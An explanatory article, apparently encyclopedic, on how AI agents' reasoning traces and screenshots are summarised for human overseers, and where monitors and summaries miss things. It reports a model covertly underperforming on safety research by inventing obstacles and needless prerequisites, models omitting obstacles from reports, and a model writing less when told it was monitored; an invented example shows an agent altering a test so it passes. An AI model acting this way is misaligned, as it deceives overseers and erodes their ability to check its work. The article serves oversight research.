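# Automatic summaries of AI reasoning and visual records for human oversight

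## The records an AI leaves and why they are summarised

An automatic summary of AI reasoning is one AI model's short account of the record another AI system left while it worked. This record, called a trace, contains everything the system wrote, did, saw and received from its tools between getting a task and finishing it. People who supervise AI systems use summaries because traces have grown too long to read. The model that writes the summary is the summariser, and the person or team who decides what to do about the AI system is the overseer.

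### What a trace contains

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write at length before it answers or acts, and the text it writes first is its chain of thought. A reasoning model that has to work out how many days lie between 3 March and 17 May might write this (the example is invented, like the others here):

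> March has 31 days, so 28 remain after the 3rd. April adds 30, which makes 58. Add 17 for May: 75. Wait, does the user count both end dates? That would give 76. "Between" suggests not. 75.

The answer may be just "75 days". The doubt about the end dates appears only in the raw (unedited) chain of thought.

An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which carries out a task over many steps. A step typically has some reasoning, an action, and an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. The ordered steps of one run form its trajectory. Here is a short one from an agent that pays an office's bills:

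1. Reasoning: the March invoices should be in the shared folder. Action: list the folder. Observation: 14 files.
2. Reasoning: two files carry the same invoice number. Action: open both. Observation: same amount, different bank accounts.
3. Reasoning: the newer file is probably a correction. Action: pay the newer one. Observation: payment accepted.

Some traces consist largely of visual sequences, which are ordered sets of images. These can be screenshots, camera video, or images that a model generates as steps in its reasoning. Suppose a browser agent books a flight and stores four screenshots. They show a search form with the date 12 June, a list of fares, a payment page with a small travel insurance box ticked, and a confirmation page with a total 31 euros above the fare. If the agent's text never mentions insurance, the only evidence of it is the tick, a few pixels wide, in the third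 image and the higher total in the fourth.

Real traces are far longer than these. Take a run of 13 million tokens, which at least one real run has reached. At the common rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token, that makes about 9.75 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 39,000 minutes, or 650 hours, which is sixteen working weeks for a single pass through a single run. (The estimate is loose in both directions. Code and tool output use more tokens per word than prose does, and nobody reads code at 250 words a minute.)

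So developers use other models to review traces for people. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation, reports that it is now typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. A monitor here is a model that reads a trace or a summary of it and judges whether something is wrong. At OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models examine an agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript and decide whether a human needs to step in. Human responders get an alert when the system finds evidence of a problem, so they start from what the models picked out.

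### Two gaps between the model and the overseer

Information can be lost at two points before it reaches the overseer. First, the trace may not reflect the model's computation, which consists of arithmetic on activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. How well the trace reflects that computation is called its faithfulness. Second, a summariser condenses the trace, and how well the summary reflects the trace is called its fidelity.

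The accuracy of a summary is separate from the accuracy of the trace it summarises. If the trace gives a false account of why the model acted, a perfectly faithful summary will repeat that account and mislead the overseer. A summariser can also leave out the sentence in which a model wrote exactly what it was about to do.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make similar but finer distinctions. They rank what an observer might see by its distance from the computation: internal activations, then the raw reasoning trace, then a processed trace such as a company's summary of the model's thinking, then the explanation in a user interface or report. Each step away can lose or distort information. They argue that summarising a raw trace may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor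 needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the calendar example, such a summary would report a count of 75 days and omit the uncertainty about end dates. Their experiments cover only activations and raw traces, so they do not test these claims about summaries and leave the effects of summarising to later work.

Their results make it harder to blame a summary when a monitor misses a problem. They gave 200 code-analysis tasks to an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-14B, which had to decide whether a piece of code contained a security flaw. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses on 59 held-out tasks. Although the jurors saw the code, the full reasoning trace, the final answer and the reference answer, they matched the human grade in only 42% of cases. A rule that always answers "correct" would have scored 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B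 and two larger models, the jury recognised just 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A monitor can therefore fail even with the full trace, and one that fails on a summary may have failed on the full trace as well. Separating the summariser's errors from the monitor's requires comparing the monitor's performance on both.

Agents also summarise their own runs, since most end with a report to the user. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI rates those two models more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to omit known obstacles when they report their work. This is a failure of the second kind, because the obstacle is in the trace but the report leaves it out.

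### How far a trace reflects the model in late 2026

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody can yet read a large model's computation well enough to compare it with the text. Most research therefore measures monitorability, which is how reliably a reader can infer some property of an AI's behaviour from its trace. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits that intention. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

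Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two decent reasons to expect a chain of thought to contain something useful. The first is the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes information through a limited number of layers for each token. If a calculation needs more serial steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back, so on hard enough tasks the chain of thought works as memory. The second is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models caught misbehaving whose traces contained phrases such as "Let's hack". They caution that, even on hard tasks, the incriminating part of the reasoning might not appear in the text, and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all.

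Earlier evidence that traces leave things out came largely from experiments with hints. A researcher adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and checks whether the model's answer changes to C. If it does and the chain of thought never mentions the expert, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that chains of thought are incomplete. Li and colleagues tested hints from authority, and a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones on a small balanced set. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning trace helped.

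By the end of 2025, the results were fairly favourable overall. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) combined 13 evaluations, some developed from the hint experiments, across 24 environments. It found that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable" and that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor than short ones. In almost every setting, a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what earns reward, did not visibly reduce monitorability at the scales of the time, although that finding rested on two training runs. In March 2026, OpenAI still considered models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

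OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. One cause seems to be a design that loops information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model does more computation before it writes each token. Astra can often answer easier problems with no chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, replied to critics that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That may well be true and offers some reassurance about Astra, but much less about successors that loop more.

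Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks by instructing models to modify their reasoning. For chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra it was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less, and some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls, with no chain of thought. A summariser given such a run could describe Astra's actions but would have no stated reasons to summarise.

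OpenAI followed with a more general study on 10 November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines two measurable proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes. Models that predict text better after their initial training reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The study calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Inc. Russia cautions, based on the same research, that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor in some trials, and that control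 does not prove intent to deceive.

The British findings show the same trend. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a May report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, described the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal then available, but one under significant pressure. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties since tracked in tests of unreleased frontier models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. On this evidence, chains of thought are still worth reading, but they are a worse guide than they were a year earlier, and the absence of warning signs in a trace is now less reassuring.

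OpenAI researchers noticed that on safety research tasks Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, relays from OpenAI's report that the chain of thought in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In a controlled comparison of matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Most of the difference remained after the researchers excluded runs in which Astra explicitly refused or explicitly decided to withhold help. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, saw no evidence of strategy and thought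 a simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks dubious and avoids saying so. Whether or not the behaviour was strategic, even an excellent summary of one of these sessions might have described the work as having run into technical obstacles.

### Accuracy and completeness in a 40-step run

Fidelity has two parts. A summary is accurate if the trace supports everything in it, and complete if it includes everything in the trace that matters for the overseer's decision. An invented coding run shows how a summary can fail at each.

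A company asks an agent to repair a function that calculates postage and to get the project's 31 tests to pass. Each test runs the function on a known case and compares the result with an expected value. By step 22 the agent has rewritten the function and 30 tests pass. In the last test, the expected price for a two-kilo parcel is 12.50 euros, but the function returns 11.90. At step 23 the agent changes 12.50 to 11.90 in the test file, although nothing in the trace suggests that 12.50 was wrong. It spends the remaining 17 steps running the tests, tidying the code, updating the documentation and preparing the change for approval.

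The overseer has to decide whether to accept the new code. Step 23 is a decisive detail, a part of the trace that would change the decision if the overseer saw it. Whether a detail is decisive depends on the decision. Step 23 matters no more than any other step to someone who only wants to know how much computing time the run used.

Suppose the summariser writes, "The agent rewrote the postage function, finished with all 31 tests passing, tidied the code and updated the documentation." All of this is true, and an overseer could confirm each claim against the trace and still approve a function that charges the wrong price. The summary is incomplete, and checking the claims it contains will not reveal the omission.

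Another summariser writes: "The agent rewrote the postage function, fixed the tests and updated the documentation." This summary includes step 23, but "fixed" implies that the test was broken, which the trace does not support, and the plural turns one altered test into several. This is a distortion, a failure of accuracy. Distortions include outright invention, softening, overgeneralising and putting events in the wrong order. For example, a summary that said the agent changed the test before it rewrote the function could make the test change look like a planned change of prices. A suspicious overseer who reads the distorted summary can at least ask how the tests were fixed, whereas the omission gives them nothing to ask about.

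A better summary need not be much longer. This one has fewer than thirty words: "At step 23 the agent changed the expected price in the one failing test from 12.50 to 11.90 and gave no reason; all 31 tests then passed."

In a slightly different version of the trace, the chain of thought at step 23 reads, "The expected price comes from last year's tariff, so I will update it." A summariser can accurately report the edit and the stated reason, and can add that the agent never opened a tariff. It cannot determine whether the tariff influenced the edit or whether the model produced a respectable reason for getting the last test to pass. The overseer can look up the tariff to check whether the new price is right, but this would not show why the agent changed it.

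## How long written reasoning is summarised

Whether the overseer sees step 23 depends partly on how the trace is summarised. Researchers developed most summarising procedures on novels, which posed the same problem before agents' traces did. A novel was too long for the model, and a person needed more than a working day to read it and check the summary. Traces are harder to summarise in one respect, because an agent can alter a test in one line, while a novelist usually gives an important event a few pages.

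### One pass over the whole trace

The simplest method is to give a summariser model the entire trace and an instruction such as "Describe what the agent did in at most 400 tokens". Because the model receives the whole trace, it can in principle connect a failing test at step 22 with the edit at step 23 and the passing test run that follows.

This only works if the trace fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. A few years later some models could take more than 100,000, and *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) tried feeding them whole novels in one step. A trace of 13 million tokens will usually still need splitting.

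The typical failure is uneven coverage. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared ways of summarising 100 newly published books. When they gave Anthropic's Claude 2 the books in chunks of 88,000 tokens, its summaries tended to favour the end of a book. Its summary of a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda left out the first generation entirely. Claude 2 is long obsolete, so we can't infer from this how often current models do the same. The example still shows that a summary can omit part of a book and read fluently, with no visible gap.

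### The recursive method and its origin

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise books in order to study scalable oversight, not to save readers time. Scalable oversight is the problem of training models on tasks that are very hard or slow for people to check. Their labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Splitting the job into parts cut the time needed for each piece of human work by a factor of more than 50.

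The method takes a book of any length and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the text into passages of about 600 tokens. An average book yields about 200.
2. Summarise each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. Join 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries and summarise the joined text in at most 192 tokens.
4. Join up to eight of the results and summarise again, now in at most 384 tokens. Repeat until one summary remains.

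This is hierarchical summarisation. Chunk and merge is the same procedure with a single round of merging. A fixed program cut up the text, and every task in the tree was to shorten a text, so one model could learn to do them all. With each passage, the model also received as many preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, which gave it some context from earlier in the text.

Labellers first wrote summaries for GPT-3 to imitate. Later they picked the better of two summaries that the model had written of the same text. These choices trained a reward model to predict what a labeller would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model rated highly. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one. Training began with the opening passages of books and then moved up the tree, because merging is hard to practise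 on bad summaries.

Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. This matters for oversight because a merge that condensed its input well would earn a good rating even if the crucial fact had been lost one level below. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labellers go back to the book might have reduced the build-up of errors, but they decided against it because of the short context windows of the time and the extra complexity.

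The main test used 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any single step in the tree, as one would expect if errors accumulate from one level to the next. Even moving the points where the program cut the text noticeably changed the final summaries.

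Splitting books into passages caused some of the failures. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model reported a marriage proposal because only the rest of the chapter makes clear that the invitation is to a dance. Wu and colleagues also point to mystery novels, where a detail may become important only hundreds of pages later, and to themes that build up from hints too small to appear in any chapter summary. An agent's trace can have both problems. For example, a file downloaded at step 4 may look harmless until the agent runs it at step 30.

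### What has replaced it

Later systems kept the tree but dropped the special training. Chang and colleagues describe a version that needs only three prompts to a general-purpose model: one to summarise a chunk, one to merge summaries, and one to merge summaries using earlier merged summaries as context. LangChain, a widely used open-source library, includes the method, and Anthropic has built a monitoring system on it. Larger context windows also allow much bigger chunks, so the tree needs fewer levels.

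Fewer levels help because repeated merging can amplify invented content, as Ou and Lapata (2025) observe in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They tested three ways to bring the source text back in: replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant source passages, refining the summaries with those passages as evidence, and tying the summaries to the source with citations. On legal and narrative texts, with Llama 3.1 models, adding source text consistently beat plain merging. Refinement tended to work best when an extraction step had chosen the passages. A model that merges summaries of a trace should therefore be able to consult the original trace.

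### Step 23 in a million tokens

Suppose the postage run from the previous section produced a million tokens, most of them file contents and test output. A program cuts the trace into 100 chunks of 10,000 tokens. The summariser reduces each chunk to 200 tokens, then condenses the resulting 20,000 tokens into a 400-token report. The report is 2,500 times shorter than the trace and has room for an average of four tokens, or about three words, per chunk.

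The first danger is that splitting the text can separate an event from its context before the model writes anything. With 40 steps of equal length, the cuts might put the failing test in chunk 55, the edit in chunk 57 and the clean test run in chunk 58. A model that receives only chunk 57 gets a price change from 12.50 to 11.90 in a test file. That chunk doesn't show that the test was failing or that the faulty function returned 11.90, so the edit could be a routine price update. Missing context also caused the marriage proposal error, but here it makes a serious event look trivial rather than the reverse. Passing along earlier summaries, as Wu and colleagues did, helps if the summary of chunk 55 mentions the failure.

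The summariser must then fit the chunk into 200 tokens. The edit takes up perhaps 40 of the chunk's 10,000 tokens, so its proportional share of the summary would be less than one token. It will be included only if the model gives it more weight than its length suggests.

If the detail survives, the merge offers the best chance of catching the problem, because the failure, the edit and the clean run are now close together in the same 20,000 tokens. But "all 31 tests pass" is a natural way to condense all three, and the merged summary has only 400 tokens to cover these and 99 other chunk summaries. At the same rates, a longer run of 13 million tokens would produce 260,000 tokens of chunk summaries, and a developer might well add a middle level that merges them in groups of ten. The table shows wording that would keep or lose the detail at each level.

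| Level | Wording that keeps step 23 | Wording that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk summary | "Changed the expected price in the two-kilo test from 12.50 to 11.90; gave no reason." | "Reviewed the price tables and worked on the two-kilo case." |
| Group summary, in a deeper tree | "One test failed until the agent changed its expected price to match the function." | "Resolved the last failing test." |
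| Final report | "The 31st test passes only because the agent altered it." | "All 31 tests pass." |

Once one level of summary drops a detail, later levels can't restore it unless they go back to the trace, so small losses add up. If each of three levels independently kept a detail 90% of the time, the final report would contain it 73% of the time. The 90% figure is made up, and real losses are unlikely to be independent, because a detail that the model treats as unimportant at one level will probably be treated the same way at the next.

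### A running summary

A running summary avoids some of the problems caused by splitting the text into chunks, because the model reads the chunks in order and keeps a summary of what came before. It summarises the first chunk, then uses the second chunk to update that summary, and continues this way through the rest. Whenever the summary exceeds a set limit, the model compresses it in response to a separate prompt. The output is the summary as it stands after the last chunk.

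This method works fairly well for step 23 at first. By chunk 57 the running summary may already contain "30 of 31 tests pass; the two-kilo parcel fails", so the model has the context it needs to interpret the edit correctly. But the sentence about the edit must then remain intact through 43 more updates. If each update had just a 1% chance of deleting or blurring it, the sentence would reach the end intact in about 65% of cases. The typical failure of this method is that later material gradually displaces early material.

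Chang and colleagues compared running summaries with hierarchical merging using GPT-4. Four annotators marked passages that confused them and found 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. They preferred the running summaries for detail (83% to 11%), but the merged ones for structure (59% to 35%) and overall (54% to 44%). Fewer updates made running summaries more coherent. Increasing Claude 2's chunk size from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens cut the number of chunks in an average-length book from about 93 to three, and the share of sentences without a coherence error rose from 78.6% to 90.9%.

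These figures are weak evidence of which method would keep step 23. The annotators had only the summaries, so they could notice a character who appeared without explanation, but not a missing chapter whose absence left nothing unexplained. The preference for detail also applies whether or not the details are correct or important.

Practical considerations may settle the choice anyway. *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods on cost alone, because the quality of a summary is hard to measure objectively. Merging is quick once a run has ended, since the chunks can be summarised in parallel. A running summary must process the chunks in order, but an overseer can read it while the agent is still working and can still be stopped.

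### Extraction

Extraction selects the passages of a trace that meet a given criterion and returns them unchanged, so their wording can't be softened as it was in the "fixed the tests" example. In a monitoring method called extract-and-evaluate, a model then judges only the selected passages.

*HANSEL* (2026) applies extraction to web agents. Its developers found that only a small fraction of the pages an agent visited contributed directly to its final answer. Their system starts with the raw log of every action and page state. A language model identifies the pages that supplied evidence for the answer and extracts the relevant snippets from each. It also writes a title and a short description of what the agent did on each page, so the result is part extraction and part summary.

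The criterion for selecting evidence determines what a summary can leave out. *HANSEL* helps a user check an answer, so it leaves out pages that contributed nothing to that answer. Those pages may matter to an overseer who is worried about the agent's conduct. If an agent looking for a hotel typed the user's passport number into an unrelated site, the evidence for its hotel recommendation would not include that site.

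Extracted passages can also be hard to understand. Wu and colleagues observe that extraction does badly on novels because a single sentence tends to describe something very small. Similarly, the line in a trace that changes 12.50 to 11.90 is accurate and decisive, but an overseer also needs to know which file it comes from and what happened just before.

### A summary that answers a set question

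An overseer can ask a specific question instead of asking what happened. Usually, a search component finds the parts of the text most relevant to the question, and a model then writes a summary from those parts alone. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) tests this on books, with each summary limited to one aspect of the story.

If the question is "Did the agent change any test, and what reason did it give?", the summary can report step 23 and leave out the documentation and code tidying. If the question is whether the agent opened files outside the project, the answer will be a correct and reassuring no, and the reader won't learn about the changed test. The method therefore works best for problems that someone has anticipated. It can also fail on a good question if the search misses the relevant passage. For example, a search that relies on matching words might miss the change if the agent wrote "align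 the expected value" and the file name does not contain the word "test".

### A form with fixed fields

A summariser can be given a form, which is a list of fields to fill in from the trace, the same for every run. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use such forms for agents that repair software. A full benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per agent, so they want to estimate the score from a small sample of tasks. The form is also relevant to oversight because it restricts what the summariser can write.

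A program first extracts the action steps from logs in various formats. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes a process summary with four fields: the goal of the task, the context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. The prompt instructs the model to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer unrecorded reasoning or whether the work was correct.

These two prohibitions would help at step 23. In the field for edits, the summariser may write "changed the expected price in one test from 12.50 to 11.90", but not "fixed the test", or "updated the test to the new tariff" if the trace contains no such reason. The form still can't ensure that the summariser reports this edit. A model can list only the rewritten function and the documentation, and the form will look complete.

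The ban on judging correctness also has a drawback, because an overseer should not expect the resulting summaries to reveal whether an agent succeeded. Duan and colleagues converted the summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and compared agents that had attempted the same task. The average distance between a successful and an unsuccessful run was only 0.005 greater than the average distance between runs with the same outcome. For the submitted code changes, the gap was 0.033. Distance between vectors is a crude measure, and the summaries were meant to record process. They did carry useful information, since leaving them out of the selection of sample tasks raised the average error in the estimated scores from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points. The summariser in this study also had the benchmark's reference solution, which helped it pick out the relevant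 files but would not be available for a new task.

*GenMem* (2026), by contrast, asks the summariser to judge the run by noting signs of success and failure. Its nine-field form likewise forbids invented tools, sources and calculations. If a run contains only a final answer, the summariser must mark it as having little evidence and not claim to have observed a procedure. One field lists the "decisive steps", meaning those that most affected the final answer. An overseer may care more about a different detail, such as a deleted backup that had no effect on the answer.

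A form makes omissions easier to notice when its fields require an explicit answer. A summariser can fill in "Edits made" with any selection of edits, but "Tests altered: yes or no; if yes, list each one" forces it either to report step 23 or to state something false that a check can catch.

### Source links, quotations and a second model

The most basic check built into the summarising method itself is a link to the source. A tree of summaries provides these links with almost no extra work. Wu and colleagues note that someone with access to all the levels can trace an isolated fact in the final summary down to the original text. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, create the links before any model has interpreted the trace. An ordinary program divides the run into units, such as a paragraph of the agent's response or a tool call together with its result.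 Each unit keeps an identifier, its original content and its location, and the units are later arranged in a graph of the agent's behaviour. No language model takes part in the division, so none can garble or invent a unit at this stage. A model may still attach the wrong unit to a claim later, and the links help only if an overseer follows them.

Quotations allow a stricter test because they can be matched against the original text. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) devised a structured report on misbehaviour called MoME. The monitor goes through a checklist of eight kinds of misbehaviour, including copying, exploiting the way answers are graded, and inventing a justification after guessing. For each, it must state whether the problem is present and supply exact quotations as evidence. It also gives a severity, a rationale and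 a level of confidence. When the researchers selected reports to train a better monitor, they kept only those in the required format whose evidence exactly matched the original reasoning or answer, to exclude fabricated evidence. They do not describe using this match to check live reports, but a plain text search could easily do so.

A report can quote a trace word for word and still misstate what the words mean. Yang and colleagues describe a model that received a question with planted metadata giving the answer as C. The model worked out B, raised the possibility that the metadata was wrong, and stayed with B. The monitor still flagged it for relying on the metadata, and any sentence quoted from that reasoning would have passed a word-for-word match. A text search alone also doesn't distinguish an agent's own reasoning from a web page the agent read, although "delete all backups" is alarming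 in the agent's reasoning and much less so on the page.

A second model can test the meaning of a summary's claims by splitting the summary into single statements, finding the relevant part of the trace for each, and deciding whether that part supports the statement. Chang and colleagues mention an early tool of this type, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which breaks generated text into individual facts before checking them. A competent verifier would mark "The agent fixed the tests" as unsupported. The verifier can also make mistakes, particularly if it is the same model as the summariser and misses the same errors.

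Source links, matched quotations and verified claims test only accuracy, so "all 31 tests pass" would satisfy all three. Testing completeness means starting from the trace. Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they had a model answer questions about a story using their summaries instead of the full text. Its answers overlapped more with the reference answers when it had the summaries from one level below the top than when it had only the final one, scoring 21.0 and 18.5 respectively on a standard measure of word overlap. So the last merge dropped some of the information needed to answer the questions. For an agent's run, the questions might come from the trace itself, such as whether the summary accounts for every file the agent changed. An ordinary program can list those files, and the list would include the altered test file.

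### Context compaction

Agents also use summaries to continue their own work, through a process called context compaction. When a long run has nearly filled the context window, the software around the agent can have a model summarise the history so far, replace the older part of the conversation with the summary, and let the agent carry on from there. This may look just like a running summary, and the same model may write both, but a compacted history is written for the agent. It should contain what the agent needs for its next steps, such as open tasks, file names and decisions already made, whereas an overseer wants to know what the agent did and whether any of it was wrong. A good compaction might drop the old price once the 31st test passes, because the agent no longer needs it.

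The summaries in *GenMem* describe finished runs, as an overseer's summary would, but they are for agents that will reuse the procedure in later work.

Unlike errors in an overseer's summary, errors in compaction can also affect the agent's later work, because the agent acts on the compacted text. Suppose compaction after step 23 leaves the line "tests updated to current prices". The agent no longer has the original edit in its context to check this against, so it may repeat the claim in the documentation at step 30 and again in its final report. A summariser that starts from the compacted history will pass the error on, and a verifier that checks the report against the same history will find support for it. The overseer's summariser therefore needs the full log from before each compaction, which the software has to save separately.

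## How sequences of images are summarised

An agent's full log may also contain images. Before summarising them, a model has to choose which ones to look at and put their contents into words, and it can lose a decisive detail at either step. Which details are decisive depends on where the images come from. For example, someone checking an office agent's screenshots needs different details from someone investigating why a robot dropped a cup.

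### Screenshots at fixed intervals

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen. It receives a screenshot, clicks or types, and receives another screenshot. Its overseer mostly wants to know whether it finished the task and whether it did anything that nobody asked for. The action log isn't enough to answer these questions, because an entry like "click at (612, 344)" doesn't show what was under the pointer. Experienced reviewers can answer them from the recording, but *AgentHorizon* (2026) notes that reviewing long runs is expensive.

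The simplest way to shorten a recording is to keep one frame every few seconds. For *StreamEmbed* (2026), a system that finds stored screenshots on request, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out 184 tasks on a virtual computer and saved a screenshot every five seconds. They describe an emerging practice where agents perform tasks and people later check what the agents did.

A recorder that saves frames at fixed intervals can miss a short event. Suppose a dialog box asks whether to share a folder with the whole company, and the agent accepts after 2 seconds. If the recorder saves a frame every 10 seconds, and its timing is independent of the agent's, the chance that a frame shows the dialog is 2/10, so the recording will miss it four times out of five.

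The chance of catching an event is its time on screen divided by the interval between frames, up to a maximum of 1. A 5-second interval would raise the chance of catching the dialog to 0.4. A 2-second interval would catch it every time, but an eight-hour day would then produce 14,400 frames instead of 2,880. If a summariser reads only every tenth frame of the original recording to save money, the effective interval grows to 100 seconds and the chance falls to 0.02.

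*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes current agents as taking one screenshot per action, typically 3 to 5 seconds apart, with no sound. Because the timing follows the agent's actions, a notification that appears just after a click and closes itself before the next screenshot can be missed every time the run is repeated. No summariser can recover it, because it isn't in the trace.

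Li and Shi gave an AI agent a recorder that samples the screen about three times a second between actions, a transcript of any speech, and short written descriptions of what is new on screen. On 100 browser tasks that require following changing images or sound, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82 with these additions and 38 with ordinary screenshots. About 19 points of the gain came from a better organised prompt, and the other 25 or so came from what the agent could now see and hear.

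### Choosing screenshots by change or by relevance

Li and Shi's recorder captures three frames a second, which is too many to keep, so it discards most of them. It compares each new frame with the last one it kept and skips the new one if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. Each remaining frame, called a keyframe, stands for a stretch of the recording. Screens that rarely change produce few keyframes, and only about 28% of the agent's steps produced any.

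The size of a change is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose an agent changes a price in a spreadsheet from 12.50 to 11.90. Two digits change, and if each occupies a block of 10 by 16 pixels, at most 320 pixels differ. That is about 0.035% of a 1280 by 720 screen, so the edit would have to be nearly 30 times larger to reach the 1% needed to count as a change.

Lowering the threshold enough to detect the price change would also make the recorder keep many frames of loading spinners, since a 32 by 32 pixel spinner can change up to 1,024 pixels at a time. If the threshold stays at 1%, the new price may still appear in a later keyframe, once something bigger has changed, but nothing will mark it as new, and the agent may have scrolled past it by then. This is less of a problem for Li and Shi's agent, which also receives an ordinary screenshot after every action, than it would be for a summariser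 that relied on the 1% rule alone.

Another filter compares the content of frames instead of their pixels. A model such as CLIP converts each frame into a vector, and the recorder keeps the frame if its vector is far enough from the last keyframe's. This should ignore most spinners, but it will probably also miss the altered price, because the image still shows nearly the same spreadsheet.

When Li and Shi compared five ways of choosing frames, including random choice, the agent's success rate stayed between 56% and 58%. They conclude that the choice of method hardly matters. That seems reasonable for an agent that needs any glimpse of a playing video, but an overseer looking for one altered price needs the frame that shows it.

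Cropping makes small changes easier to see. The method in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) compares the screenshots before and after an action and keeps only a tight crop of the region that the action changed. The crops are meant as a memory for agents, but an overseer could use them too. In the spreadsheet example, the new price would fill much of the crop, but a warning that appeared in a far corner of the screen might be left out.

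A summariser can also choose screenshots according to what the overseer needs to establish. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system that judges whether an agent completed a web task. It works roughly as follows:

1. Write a list of separate success criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run.
2. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
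3. For each criterion, keep the few highest-scoring screenshots and describe the evidence in them.
4. Score the run against the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's own claims.
5. Go through the run again for side effects that the criteria did not anticipate.

For the earlier flight booking with the unmentioned travel insurance, the criteria might be the correct date, the lowest fare and a completed booking. The search form, the list of fares and the confirmation page are the best evidence for these, so the chosen screenshots may not include the payment page with the tick. Step 5 is meant for such cases, but it works only if the model notices the tick. Rosset and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that buys a warranty when the user wanted only the product.

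Earlier judges either processed many screenshots in one prompt or processed only the last few. Rosset and colleagues report that their system wrongly passes failed runs in 1% to 8% of cases, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two of those judges. They credit the whole design for this, and the better criteria alone accounted for roughly half of the gain in agreement with people, so the result only indirectly supports their way of choosing screenshots.

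### Joining each screenshot to the action around it

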